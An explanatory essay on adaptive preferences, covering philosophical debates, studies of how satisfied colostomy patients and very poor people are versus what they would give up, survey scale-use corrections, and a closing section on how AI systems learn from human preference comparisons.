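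Bruckner's test gives plausible results for most of the Jayammas. The one who thinks the job is dull would probably change her mind if she noticed that she knew nothing about it, while the one who deliberately stopped wanting it would stand by her decision. But the woman who believes that men should be in charge would also endorse her preference, so the result depends a good deal on what she knows when she reflects. Epictetus describes girls of fourteen who see that men value them only for pleasure and so put all their hopes in their looks. Breakey expects that they wouldn't endorse this if they knew what other kinds of happiness were open to them and how soon the kind they had chosen would end.

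That is probably true of many of them, but it adds an information requirement to the test. If the test requires too little information, anyone who is used to her life will pass, and if it requires full knowledge of every alternative, hardly anyone will, including people with every advantage. A reasonable compromise would be to ask whether she would endorse her preference if she knew what the main options denied to her were like.

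Even a rational adaptive preference has limited authority. Breakey argues that it gives other people a reason to respect a person's decisions about her own life, but not to distribute opportunities the same way to everyone. If the kiln offers Jayamma the job and she turns it down, nobody should make her take it. But she stopped wanting the job because of a rule she couldn't change, so her not wanting it is no reason to keep the rule for her daughters.

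### Is adaptation itself the problem?

Dale Dorsey thinks philosophers have given adaptation too much importance. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) takes no position on whether the usual examples are bad, but argues that if they are, adaptation can't be what makes them bad. Some other fault must be responsible, and non-adaptive preferences can have it too. For example, the cinema audience's craving for ice cream has a hidden cause, although ice cream was on sale the whole time. Similarly, a rich man who neglects his health and friendships out of laziness lacks things on Nussbaum's list, although nobody has restricted his options.

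Khader seems to have an answer, because her definition requires bad conditions and the rich man's are excellent. But bad conditions don't seem to make the preference itself any worse. Someone who refuses medicine because she grew up without doctors and someone who refuses it because of a fad will both stay ill. The conditions matter more for deciding what public institutions should do, which is Khader's main concern. Khader also accepts that an adaptive preference can be a rational response to bad options, and her book's reviewer asks why we shouldn't then just call it a choice made under bad conditions.

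Eftekhari replies to Dorsey that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive error, since the fox changes his view of how the grapes taste because he can't reach them. This explains what is wrong with the fox. But a father who thinks a dreary school play was brilliant because his daughter was in it makes much the same mistake, and nothing was out of his reach. Both the fox and the father let something irrelevant change their assessment. So Dorsey's claim still holds, at least if we want the most general explanation of the mistake.

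Satisfaction with a bad situation is awkward for desire theorists, who have few ways to explain what is wrong with it. *The Desire Machine* imagines a machine that alters your brain so that you want everything that actually happens. All your desires are then fulfilled and you have no motivation to change anything, but most people would think you were worse off. A desire theorist could judge a change of desires by the desires you had before it. But then someone who wanted to be an astronaut at five would have been wrong to stop wanting it, because giving up a desire makes it less likely to be fulfilled. If you judge by the desires you have afterwards, easily fulfilled desires are better, and the machine gives you the best ones possible.

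The theorist could instead require new desires to extend the old ones coherently. That would rule out the desires the machine produces, but also many that come with growing up, since few adults' desires coherently extend what they wanted at five. The paper's own solution is that desires, like fears, can be fitting or unfitting, and that a fulfilled desire does you more good the more desirable its object is. After using the machine, you would want every injustice in the world to happen, and that desire is unfitting however you came by it. Dorsey could accept this explanation, because it applies equally to someone born with the desire. But a desire theorist who accepts it has given up the idea that what is good for a person depends only on what she wants.

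Even if adaptation doesn't explain what is wrong with a preference, it can be a reason to examine that preference. A witness who owes the defendant money may be telling the truth, but the jury should know about the debt. Jayamma lost interest in the promotion soon after learning she couldn't have it, which is a reason to ask her what is wrong with the job.

### Whose satisfaction gets questioned?

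People don't scrutinise everyone's preferences equally. Many disabled people say that their lives are going well, and others often put this down to adaptation. In her book *The Minority Body*, summarised in *Precis of The Minority Body*, Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability does not by itself make a person's life better or worse. She accepts that it can be harmful in some respects, even in a much more inclusive society, and that it can make particular people's lives worse depending on what else is true of them. She also argues that dismissing disabled people's positive reports as adaptive is usually unjustified and is a form of testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credence than she deserves.

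Barnes argues that the appeal to adaptation would also justify dismissing testimony we should accept. As Marsh (2019) presents the argument in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, someone could equally tell a gay man that he only thinks he is happy being gay because he has adapted to it. A sceptic can't dismiss what disabled people say about disability on the grounds that disability, unlike being gay, really is bad for people, because that is the point in dispute. This is a serious problem for anyone who diagnoses adaptive preferences by what a person lacks. It is less of a problem for Colburn, who asks how the preference arose, but Begon notes that many disabled people's preferences would pass Colburn's test.

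Marsh agrees that such scepticism is often troubling, but thinks the authority of a report depends on what the person is claiming. If Anita, who is deaf, says that she is happy and values being deaf, she is in a much better position to know this than a hearing stranger. If she adds that she wouldn't have been happier as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she hasn't lived. A hearing man who is sure that he would be miserable if he were deaf has the same problem. Marsh, a philosopher in Minnesota, admits to having much the same difficulty knowing whether life as a lawyer in Australia would have been happier. Anita's comparison would carry far more weight if she had once been able to hear.

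It is even harder to use testimony to support the claim that disabled people in general are no worse off, because disabled people don't all agree. Marsh quotes Eric Steinhart, who says his disabilities would not be good in any sense even without stigma, and Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a disorder that makes bones break easily. Dollar says the disorder is not good, however much wisdom comes from living with it. If we should listen to disabled people who value their disabilities, we should also listen to Steinhart and Dollar.

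Begon adds that if we never question anyone's satisfaction, people who don't recognise that others are mistreating them may get no redress, because "no one complains". Calling a preference adaptive doesn't have to be an insult. Almost everyone has some preferences with hidden causes, and a person who chooses sensibly from bad options isn't at fault for the options being bad.

That answers only part of the objection. If almost everyone has such preferences, it is unfair to question only those of poor women and disabled people while accepting whatever a satisfied lawyer says. A listener can avoid this unfairness by asking whether she would discount the lawyer's report on the same evidence. In many cases she doesn't have to discount anything, because she can believe Jayamma's report that she is satisfied and still think Jayamma is owed equal pay.

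### What evidence would justify distrust?

Before outsiders distrust someone's satisfaction with a situation that looks bad to them, they should rule out three mistakes that Khader identifies. One is to treat a choice among bad options as a preference for the one chosen, as if Jayamma walked to the kiln because she liked it. Another is to overlook a trade-off. A woman who risks catching HIV from her husband may care a great deal about her health, but she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused him. The third is to mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. The person hasn't misjudged her own preferences in any of these cases, though the first two give other people good reason to improve her options.

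Barnes suggests looking for a clear disconnect between what a person says she prefers and the rest of her life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. This test would flag many women who defend violent husbands. But Begon objects that women who have absorbed everyday sexism may feel no distress, and that things we prefer on the whole, such as having a baby, can also be stressful. Distress is therefore a reason to ask further questions, but its absence doesn't show that a person's situation is good.

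A better sign is that someone's opinion of an option fell when it became unavailable, although she learned nothing new about it. The sign is stronger if her opinion recovers as soon as the option returns, as Boris the violinist's did. Breakey thinks this is typical of people who have talked themselves into despising what they can't have. Evidence from other people in the same position can also help. If a kiln across the river starts promoting women, and most of those who had said they weren't interested apply, that is a good reason to doubt what women say at Jayamma's kiln. It also matters who was listening, because a woman who praises her job with the foreman standing next to her may not have adapted at all.

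How much evidence we need before distrusting someone's satisfaction depends on what we plan to do about it. The kiln's owners need no evidence to open the better jobs to women, because Jayamma can turn one down if she means what she says. A development agency that wants to change her preferences should have more evidence, and Khader thinks it should work out with her what a better life would be. Taking away something she values, on the grounds that she only thinks she values it, would require strong evidence about Jayamma herself, which outsiders will rarely have.

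## How satisfied are people in hard circumstances, and what would they still change?

An ostomy is a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste from the bowel empties into a bag. Patients who have one soon report nearly normal levels of happiness, as do people with paraplegia or kidney failure, according to Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*. Most healthy people expect life with an ostomy to be miserable.

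Suppose a man rates his life 7 out of 10 before an operation and 7 again a year later. His life may still be going well because what matters most to him, such as his marriage and his work, hasn't changed. He may have been miserable for some months, then adapted, and now feel much as he did before. He may have lowered his standards and now be satisfied with a life that once would not have satisfied him. Or he may be using the scale differently, giving a 7 to a life he would once have given a 5, although his opinion of such a life is the same.

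The second 7 would be misleading about how satisfied he is only if he now uses the scale differently. If he has lowered his standards, it would be misleading about how well he is doing, which was Haybron's objection to satisfaction scores and Sen's worry about the poor. Barnes would object to assuming either change just because he is disabled. Several of these explanations can be true of him at once, but researchers have found ways to test some of them.

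### What colostomy patients would give up

Researchers can also ask the man what he would give up to be rid of the colostomy. In a time trade-off survey that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, colostomy patients imagined that they had ten years to live and said how many months they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, or 15% of the ten years.

Health economists turn such answers into a value between 0, for death, and 1, for full health. If a patient thinks 102 months with a normal bowel would be as good as 120 months with a colostomy, that patient values life with a colostomy at 102 ÷ 120, or 0.85. In research from 1976, many dialysis patients were willing to give up over half their remaining years for working kidneys.

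A patient can, without contradiction, be cheerful, satisfied with his life and willing to give up a lot to change one thing about it. It is less clear whether he is content, because the survey only shows what he would do if someone offered him the exchange. He may be content with his life as a whole but not with the colostomy. Or he may be like Anna, the violinist who would audition for a better orchestra if it invited her but doesn't spend her evenings wishing for an invitation.

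The patients' high reported satisfaction would need no further explanation if they were just putting on a brave face. Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues tested for this by telephoning people with Parkinson's disease. They told half that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and told the others only that university researchers were asking people in the area about their lives. The second group didn't know that the callers knew about their illness, so they had less reason to play it down. The two groups reported equally high life satisfaction.

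In another study, researchers gave dialysis patients and healthy people handheld computers that beeped at random times for a week, and the participants recorded their mood at each beep. The two groups' moods differed only slightly. Someone whose standard for a good life has fallen may call a poor life satisfactory, but the lower standard wouldn't obviously improve his mood at a given moment. The result therefore favours real adaptation, or a life that still contains plenty to enjoy, over lower standards as the explanation.

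The researchers also tested whether patients use rating scales differently from healthy people. People with diabetes or emphysema and healthy people first rated 26 other circumstances from 0 to 100, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. The patients then rated life with their own condition more highly than healthy people did. If they had just been giving higher ratings in general, they would also have rated the other circumstances more highly, but they didn't. They also ranked their own illness as less serious relative to the other circumstances than healthy people did, which a general shift in ratings could not explain.

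These tests are good evidence that many patients really feel better than outsiders expect. They are weaker evidence about whether patients have lowered their standards, because a man with emphysema could rate a long commute exactly as his neighbour does and still expect much less of his own life than he once did. The researchers also tested different explanations on patients with different illnesses, so applying all the results to colostomy patients takes some extrapolation.

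### Is the trade-off a mistake?

If patients feel nearly normal, they might be wrong to think that a normal bowel is worth 18 months of life. People are bad at predicting their own moods, so patients may exaggerate how much happier they would be without the colostomy, just as healthy people exaggerate how miserable they would be with one.

In an experiment in Loewenstein and Ubel's article, participants thought about good and bad events in their own lives, and whether their feelings about them had faded faster than expected. After this exercise, they rated the quality of life of people with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly. In a further study, participants considered paraplegia, an amputation, a colostomy or chronic pain, and some did the exercise first. The exercise had no significant effect on how much of their lives they would give up to avoid the condition, or on how much risk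 of death they would accept to be rid of it.

So people may want to avoid a colostomy even when they realise that they would probably feel all right with one. But this is a null result from people imagining a disability, and it doesn't prove that actual patients predict their future moods correctly.

Time trade-offs have problems too. In another study, participants compared imaginary patients who all died after 30 days in intensive care. Some of these patients had better care in that last month, such as less pain or more say in their treatment. Participants chose how much shorter those patients' lives would have to be for them to seem no better off overall than the patient with poor care. The median participant took off more than seven months for an improvement in just one aspect of care. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about how a life ends, as well as how it feels at each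 moment. That may be right, but people may also give up imaginary months too readily. If so, 18 months may overstate how much the colostomy patients mind their condition. Still, patients who didn't mind at all would have had no reason to give up any time.

### Why do former patients value life with a colostomy less?

Surgeons can sometimes reverse a colostomy, which lets researchers compare current patients with former ones. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public. Although the former patients had lived with a colostomy, they valued that life less than current patients did, and about as little as the public did.

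Jeong and Cairns's *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* (2016) reports that current patients valued life with a colostomy at 0.84, former patients at 0.64 and the public at 0.63. Someone with the current patients' average value would give up about 19 months of ten years of life to be rid of a colostomy, and someone with the former patients' average value would give up about 43 months.

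Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients may have misremembered. They may have worked out how they must have felt from a general belief that colostomies are awful, instead of recalling how they had felt from day to day. That would explain why their answers were so close to the public's.

But the current patients could be the ones who are mistaken. Elster's fox decided the grapes were sour because he couldn't reach them, and a patient who can't get rid of a colostomy has a similar motive to decide it isn't so bad. After a reversal, he could admit what he really thought. Mill would probably have trusted the former patients, since he relied on people who had experienced both things they were comparing. But former patients have to rely on memory for what living with a colostomy was like. To find out who is right, researchers would need to follow the same people through the reversal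 and compare their later memories with what they said before it.

The groups may also have had different experiences. The former patients' colostomies had all been reversed, while many of the current patients presumably had permanent ones. If people adapt less well to a colostomy they expect to lose, the former patients may remember accurately that theirs were worse to live with.

Whoever is right, the gap matters for policy, because Britain decides which new drugs to pay for partly from what members of the public say they would give up to avoid a condition. By the public's value of 0.63, sparing someone ten years with a colostomy is worth 3.7 years of healthy life. By the current patients' value it is worth only 1.6, and by a measure of mood it might be worth almost nothing. Boyd (1990) found a similar difference in values between cancer patients who had colostomies and those who didn't.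 Whose values were used substantially affected how surgery that required a colostomy compared with radiotherapy that didn't.

### Permanent and reversible ostomies

Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, tested whether hope hinders adaptation. They approached 96 eligible patients who had just received an ostomy, and 74 agreed to take part and returned the first survey, a week after leaving hospital. The researchers excluded three who didn't know whether their ostomy was reversible, leaving 41 with reversible ostomies and 30 with permanent ones.

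By six months, the average satisfaction score of patients with permanent ostomies had risen from 4.06 to 4.52 on a 7-point scale, while that of patients with reversible ostomies had fallen from 4.44 to 3.95. Scores on the ladder question followed the same pattern, rising from 5.57 to 6.89 for permanent ostomies and falling from 5.80 to 5.29 for reversible ones. The two trends differed by more than chance would easily explain. The fall among the reversible patients alone was not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that they failed to adapt than that they got worse.

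Both groups had the same disability and reported similar trouble with symptoms such as leaking bags. The symptoms bothered both groups more over time. So the permanent patients can't have become more satisfied because the ostomy became easier to manage, or merely because time had passed. Other good things in their lives could explain the difference only if they had improved more for the permanent patients, and nothing in the study suggests that.

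The most likely explanation is that patients with permanent ostomies had a reason to come to terms with them. Patients who expect a reversal may put off learning to live with the bag because the effort could prove unnecessary. They may also compare their current life with the one they expect to get back. The woman in Breakey's example who burns her former lover's photographs has accepted that he isn't coming back. Accepting this would be harder for her if he kept promising to return.

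But the permanent patients may also have lowered their standards. The top of the ladder is "the best possible life for them", and a man with a permanent ostomy may come to imagine a best possible life that includes one. He would then rate himself closer to the top even if he felt no better. A man awaiting a reversal would still imagine his best possible life with a normal bowel. A diary of the patients' moods would have helped to distinguish lowered standards from emotional adaptation, but the researchers had only the two overall ratings. They acknowledge that the reversible patients' moods might have improved without the ratings showing it.

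The researchers left one of the five statements, "If I could live my life over, I would change nothing", out of the satisfaction score because they thought it would have a special meaning for people who had just acquired a disability. That was reasonable in a study of adaptation, but it was the only statement about what the patients would change. The patients whose disability was permanent may have become more satisfied while wanting a normal bowel as much as ever, as the time trade-off results suggest.

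The study was also small and lost many participants. Only 59 of the 71 patients returned the second survey, a month after leaving hospital, and 45 returned the last one. Death and declining health accounted for eight of the losses, four in each group. Thirteen patients in the reversible group had their reversals by six months, so the researchers discarded their later scores. Only 33 patients, 19 in the permanent group and 14 in the reversible group, provided usable scores at both the first and last surveys. An analysis of those 33 gave much the same results, which suggests the pattern wasn't caused by patients dropping out.

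One possible bias remains. The 14 reversible patients were still waiting for their reversals. Some may have expected to be rid of the ostomy by then, and disappointment at the delay could have lowered their satisfaction. The groups also differed in other ways. Cancer was the reason for the ostomy in 18 of the 30 permanent cases but only 7 of the 41 reversible ones, and someone who has survived cancer may be grateful for things that a patient with inflamed bowels is not. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but that is hard to do reliably with so few people.

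If the finding holds up, people can be more satisfied in one situation than in another, even though almost everyone would choose the other. Hardly anyone would choose a permanent ostomy over a temporary one. The researchers suggest only that doctors should be slower to offer hope when there isn't much, not that surgeons should provide permanent ostomies to make patients more satisfied.

### How satisfied are very poor people?

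In the best-known study of satisfaction in extreme poverty, *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001) interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, worked in brothels or slept on the streets. On average, these people were slightly dissatisfied with their lives as a whole but satisfied with particular parts of them.

The book *Authentic Happiness*, quoted in the blog post *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012), gives the scores on a scale from 1 to 3. Average satisfaction with life as a whole was 1.93, compared with 2.43 for students at Calcutta University. Satisfaction with family was 2.50 and with food 2.55. Of the specific areas of life, income scored lowest, at 2.12, but still above the middle of the scale.

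It seems odd that people could be mildly satisfied even with their incomes but dissatisfied overall. They may judge their food and income against their neighbours', but their lives against what they had hoped for. Or the interviewers may have asked about more things that were going well, such as friendships, than things that weren't, such as safety. Biswas-Diener and Diener think that close relationships account for some of the satisfaction, which would make it real well-being that comes from those relationships rather than from material conditions. This is plausible for satisfaction with family, but low expectations seem a better explanation for satisfaction with income.

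In *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, Biswas-Diener and Diener later interviewed 186 homeless people in Calcutta, in California and in a tent camp in Portland, Oregon. On average, those in Calcutta were satisfied and both American groups were slightly dissatisfied. Average ratings can't separate three possible explanations for the difference. Pavement dwellers in Calcutta may have had better company. They may also have compared themselves with other very poor people, while the Americans saw mostly people with homes. And the groups answered in different languages and may have used the scales differently.

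A 2019 survey, published in 2022, covered 164 residents of six slums in Kolkata (formerly Calcutta). Their average on the ladder question, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, was 4.27, compared with 4.01 for the general population of Delhi, a difference that could be due to chance. The slum residents therefore seemed no less satisfied than other city dwellers in India, but neither group was very satisfied. The slum residents' ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.19, so many of them must have placed themselves near the bottom of the ladder.

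Residents with higher incomes gave higher ratings, as did those with less deprivation in health, schooling and housing. This means that they hadn't adapted completely to poverty and it still bothered them. These circumstances, together with age, gender and fear of eviction, explained about 15% of the variation in ratings, so friendship, temperament and standards could also matter a lot. The residents were most satisfied with their relationships and least satisfied with their finances.

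The interviews were part of a charity's research and took place in people's homes, where relatives could have been listening. Some residents may have exaggerated their satisfaction in front of their families, while others may have stressed their troubles in the hope of getting help. Nine in ten of the residents interviewed were women, partly because the interviewers came during the day.

### Satisfaction without much money

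Ratings were much higher in a survey of places where people live mostly by farming, fishing, herding or gathering. In *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) report answers from 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents. Only 64% of the households had received any cash during the study period, and the researchers estimated that yearly cash incomes at most sites were below $1,000 per person. The average life satisfaction rating was 6.8 out of 10, with site averages ranging from 5.1 among farmers in Zimbabwe to 8.6 among farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala.

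In Gallup's worldwide poll, by contrast, no country with an output per person below $4,500 averaged above 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged above 7. This difference is partly due to the questions, because Gallup uses the ladder question, while Galbraith and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were. People generally give higher ratings for satisfaction than on the ladder, especially in poor countries. In the World Values Survey, which asked about satisfaction across whole countries, richer countries didn't have significantly higher averages than poorer ones.

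Galbraith and colleagues think that family, trust, social support and contact with nature could explain the high ratings. In their data, household wealth explained only 5% of the variation in people's ratings. Also accounting for which village people lived in raised this to 35%, and village wealth didn't explain the difference. Villages where people trust and help each other may well be satisfying places to live.

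But people in a village also share a language, a set of expectations and, in this survey, the single research partner responsible for collecting data at their site. At one site in Ghana, 174 ratings averaged 5.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so nearly everyone must have answered 5 or 6. How well their lives were going probably varied more than that. They may have agreed about what was proper to say, or the question may have come across in a way that invited a middling answer.

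The researchers checked whether their methods had affected the ratings. Some interviewers had explained the scale with a drawn line or with examples of satisfying and unsatisfying lives, and neither made a statistically significant difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because the four sites where interviewers gave examples averaged 5.8 and the other fifteen averaged 7.1, and with so few sites even a gap that large could fail to reach significance. However, the satisfaction question came after questions about money, the environment and the difficulties of climate change, which seem more likely to have lowered the ratings than raised them.

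Adaptation and low standards probably play some part as well, since someone who has never had a refrigerator may not miss one. But wealthier households in these places tended to be somewhat more satisfied, so people still cared about goods to some extent. *Happy just because*, a study of 474 adults in three Indigenous societies, found lower satisfaction, only slightly above neutral. People mostly gave reasons for their ratings when they were dissatisfied, as though moderate happiness needed no explanation. Their reasons, most often about health, are the closest these surveys come to showing what people would change.

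The ratings from Galbraith's sites support the claim that people can find their lives satisfying without much cash, but they give little evidence of how much those people would value having more. They might still want more money, or a clinic. The colostomy patients were satisfied too, and they would have given up a year and a half of life for an improvement. Nobody has reported a comparable trade-off for the villagers in Guatemala or the slum residents in Kolkata.

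### What can research on scale use separate?

Suppose a farmer and a shopkeeper both rate their lives 8. Researchers can test whether they mean the same thing by asking them to rate something that is the same for both. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* with "calibration questions", in which people rated the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100 or rated the lives of people in short written descriptions. If the shopkeeper consistently gives higher numbers than the farmer to the same circles and descriptions, her 8 for her own life probably reflects less satisfaction than his.

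In their model, a person's rating is roughly *a* + *b* × *r*, where *r* is the rating an average respondent would give. The number *a* shifts all her ratings up or down, and *b* determines how far she spreads them out. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.8, she rates a circle 50 when the average person does, but gives 82 to one that the average person rates 90. Once researchers have estimated *a* and *b* from calibration questions, they can work backwards from her other answers to the ratings an average respondent would give. With only a few calibration questions, the correction is unreliable for any one person, so Benjamin and colleagues use it to correct averages and comparisons across groups.

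They tried it on 3,358 people recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, and found large differences in how people used the scale. About three-fifths of these differences came from general habits that affected answers to many kinds of question. As a check, they asked people their height, both in feet and inches and on the 0-to-100 scale. The correction raised the correlation between the two answers from 0.49 to 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match).

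The correction hardly changed the estimated differences in life satisfaction between demographic groups, such as richer and poorer respondents. So differences in scale use don't seem to create the usual gaps between these groups, at least among people like these. The correction did change several of the estimated group differences in anxiety. It also cut the apparent inequality in well-being between individuals by more than half, although some of that reduction came from removing random errors in people's answers.

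Assuming the same about a village in Kenya would be risky. In The Unjournal's *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, a set of public reviews of the paper, one reviewer calls the method a major innovation but asks for more diverse and reliable samples. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few focal numbers on the scale, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does so. This habit can make researchers underestimate how much schooling and money contribute to satisfaction. Galbraith and colleagues looked for signs of this habit at their sites and found no systematic pattern.

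A bigger limitation is that calibration questions are much better at detecting unusual use of the rating scale than at detecting low standards. Jayamma could rate every circle exactly as the average person does and still give her life an 8 because she has never expected equal pay. Asking people to rate descriptions of other people's lives should detect low standards better, since someone who has them might also rate a poor stranger's life highly. But she might expect less for herself than for others, or fill in missing details about the stranger from her own life. Benjamin and colleagues see a trade-off, because the questions closest to life satisfaction correct for more of the relevant differences but are also the most open to bias.

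Asking people to explain their ratings can reveal information that the ratings alone leave out. *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) uses long interviews about how people answer the satisfaction question to challenge common statistical assumptions, such as that the steps on the scale are evenly spaced. An interviewer could ask someone who answers 8 whom she is comparing herself with and what a 10 would look like. This takes far longer than a survey question, but it is one of the few direct ways to learn what standard she is using.

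### Changes of scale over time

A person may also use the scale differently after her circumstances change. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this could look like adaptation to a major event, and leave the question to future research. Their results give some reason to take the possibility seriously, because when people answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, only about 55% of the variation in how high they tended to rate had persisted.

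Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, use people's memories to detect changes in how they rate their lives. If someone rated her life 7 in 2010 but later remembers it as having been a 6, she may now require a better life to give a 7. After correcting for this, they find that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although their ratings had barely changed. They also use such changes to explain why Ukrainians report about as much satisfaction as they did before the war, since people may give a 6 to a worse life in wartime than they would in peacetime.

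That is much more believable than the war having made no difference. But the method depends on memory, which can be unreliable. If the former colostomy patients misremembered life with a colostomy as worse than it was, a researcher using the same method could wrongly conclude that their scale had changed.

Behaviour can help show whether people's rating scales have changed, without relying on memory. Dissatisfied people are more likely to make big changes in their lives, such as leaving a job or a marriage. The forum post *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* argues that if people have become happier but now need to be happier to give the same rating, the link between low ratings and such changes should have weakened. Someone who rates her life a 4 today would be better off than someone who gave a 4 thirty years ago, so she would have less reason to leave. The post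 reports some evidence against the idea that people have been getting happier. The test is imperfect because how readily people leave also depends on the law, the labour market and social attitudes.

So recent methods can partly separate how people use rating scales from what they think of their lives. They are much less useful for finding out whether someone thinks well of her life because it is good or because she expects little. Separate evidence about her mood and about what she would give up to change her circumstances helps with this, but only the studies of patients provide much of either.

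### Neither happiness nor choice is enough

People don't always choose what they expect to make them most satisfied, which may help explain the colostomy patients' answers. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave people pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which would give them more well-being. One pair was an $80,000 job with enough sleep and a $140,000 job with less. The two answers agreed about 83% of the time.

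That is a high rate of agreement, though two random answers would agree half the time. The disagreements followed a pattern, so they weren't just carelessness. People's choices also depended on whether an option would give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives or social status, and on how happy it would make their families. The choices were hypothetical and the satisfaction was predicted, so the study can't show how often people's real choices maximize their satisfaction. But it suggests that many people knowingly want some things for reasons other than their own satisfaction.

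Loewenstein and Ubel explain the patients' trade-offs in the same way. Illness limits what people can do, and they may care about having more options even if they are in good spirits without them. People also want their lives to have meaning, and they make sacrifices for others that leave them stressed and tired. A wine expert may enjoy an ordinary glass less than a beginner does, but wouldn't want to lose the ability to tell good wine from bad. A government that measured only mood would see little reason to prevent paraplegia, and would ignore what people with paraplegia say they want.

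But people also choose badly. Ubel and colleagues asked people to choose between two imaginary operations for colon cancer. Each cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20% died, while with the second, 16% died and 4% survived with one of four complications, such as a colostomy or a wound that took a year to heal. Over 90% of participants said they would rather have any of these complications than die. Even so, most chose the first operation, which had the higher chance of death, and attempts to correct the mistake mostly failed. So we can't assume that whatever people choose is best for them.

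One proposal counts only the choices people make when their minds are working properly. Loewenstein and Ubel doubt that anyone can identify a malfunction without first deciding which choice was bad. For example, we trust a man's plan to use a condom more than his later failure to use one because we think he will be better off following the plan, and that judgement already depends on how his life is likely to go.

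They conclude that neither happiness nor choice alone is an adequate measure of welfare, and that policymakers have to combine the two differently for different decisions. When a patient is deciding for himself, doctors should tell him convincingly how people with a colostomy actually feel, then let him choose for whatever reasons he likes. When a government is deciding how to spend public money, a random sample of citizens could hear the same evidence, discuss it at length and make recommendations.

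This approach has no formula and leaves the final decision to the person affected. An informed patient may still choose to give up 18 months of life for a normal bowel, since the exercise about adaptation did not change people's trade-offs. Loewenstein and Ubel would accept his decision because he would no longer be making it in the mistaken belief that life with a colostomy is miserable.

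## How do AI systems learn values from stated preferences?

Colostomy patients' satisfaction ratings did not match the trade-offs they were willing to make, so it matters which question a researcher asks. Developers who want an AI system to act on people's values also have to decide what to ask. They commonly show people two of the system's answers and ask which is better.

Developers need such judgements because a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first learns only to predict how text continues. A likely continuation of a question could be another question rather than a helpful answer.

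### From comparisons to a reward model

Suppose Jayamma asks a chatbot how to get promoted at the kiln. During training, the chatbot writes two answers to a question like hers, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The chatbot then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is convenient because a reward model can score far more answers than people could read.

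To turn choices into scores, developers often use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a rater prefers A is 73%. With equal scores it is 50%, and with a lead of 3 points it is 95%. In training, developers work backwards. They know the choices, and they adjust the reward model until its scores make those choices as likely as possible. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, scores about one point apart fit best.

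Only the difference between the scores matters, so 102 and 101 would fit just as well as 2 and 1. The scores therefore have no natural zero and can't show whether either answer is good. If both answers give Jayamma terrible advice, the less terrible one still gets the higher score.

The difference between two answers' scores depends on how consistently raters choose one over the other, not on how much they care. If 99 out of 100 raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the best-fitting difference is about 4.6 points. If 73 out of 100 prefer an answer warning that some foremen dismiss women who ask for promotion, the difference is only about 1 point, although the warning may matter far more.

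Researchers also use the formula to simulate raters. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) trained a reward model on real human feedback, used it to score pairs of answers, and drew simulated choices at random with the probabilities the formula gives. This made it possible to compare training methods over 200,000 prompts without having people judge each pair. But the simulated raters always follow the formula, so such an experiment can't show where real people depart from it.

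### How much do developers still rely on people's comparisons?

Some developers now use far fewer human judgements. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that simple rules or test cases can check some tasks, such as computer programming. For other tasks, developers usually needed many human judgements to train a reward model that outputs a single number. The Chinese company DeepSeek has dropped that kind of reward model. It uses training data with written rubrics, and the model being trained grades the answers itself, reasoning about each one before scoring it. Training improves both its grading and its answers. The company reports needing "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

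Other companies describe a mixture of training methods and data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, later training aimed to make the model behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a document the company wrote for this purpose. Anthropic also uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and that reasoning allows them to follow written guidelines and policies. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* mentions reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers an older model, lists human-preference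 data.

These descriptions don't give proportions, so an outsider can't tell whether human comparisons account for half of a model's later training or a hundredth of it. Written principles and automated graders have clearly replaced some of the work of human raters, and at DeepSeek they seem to have replaced most of it.

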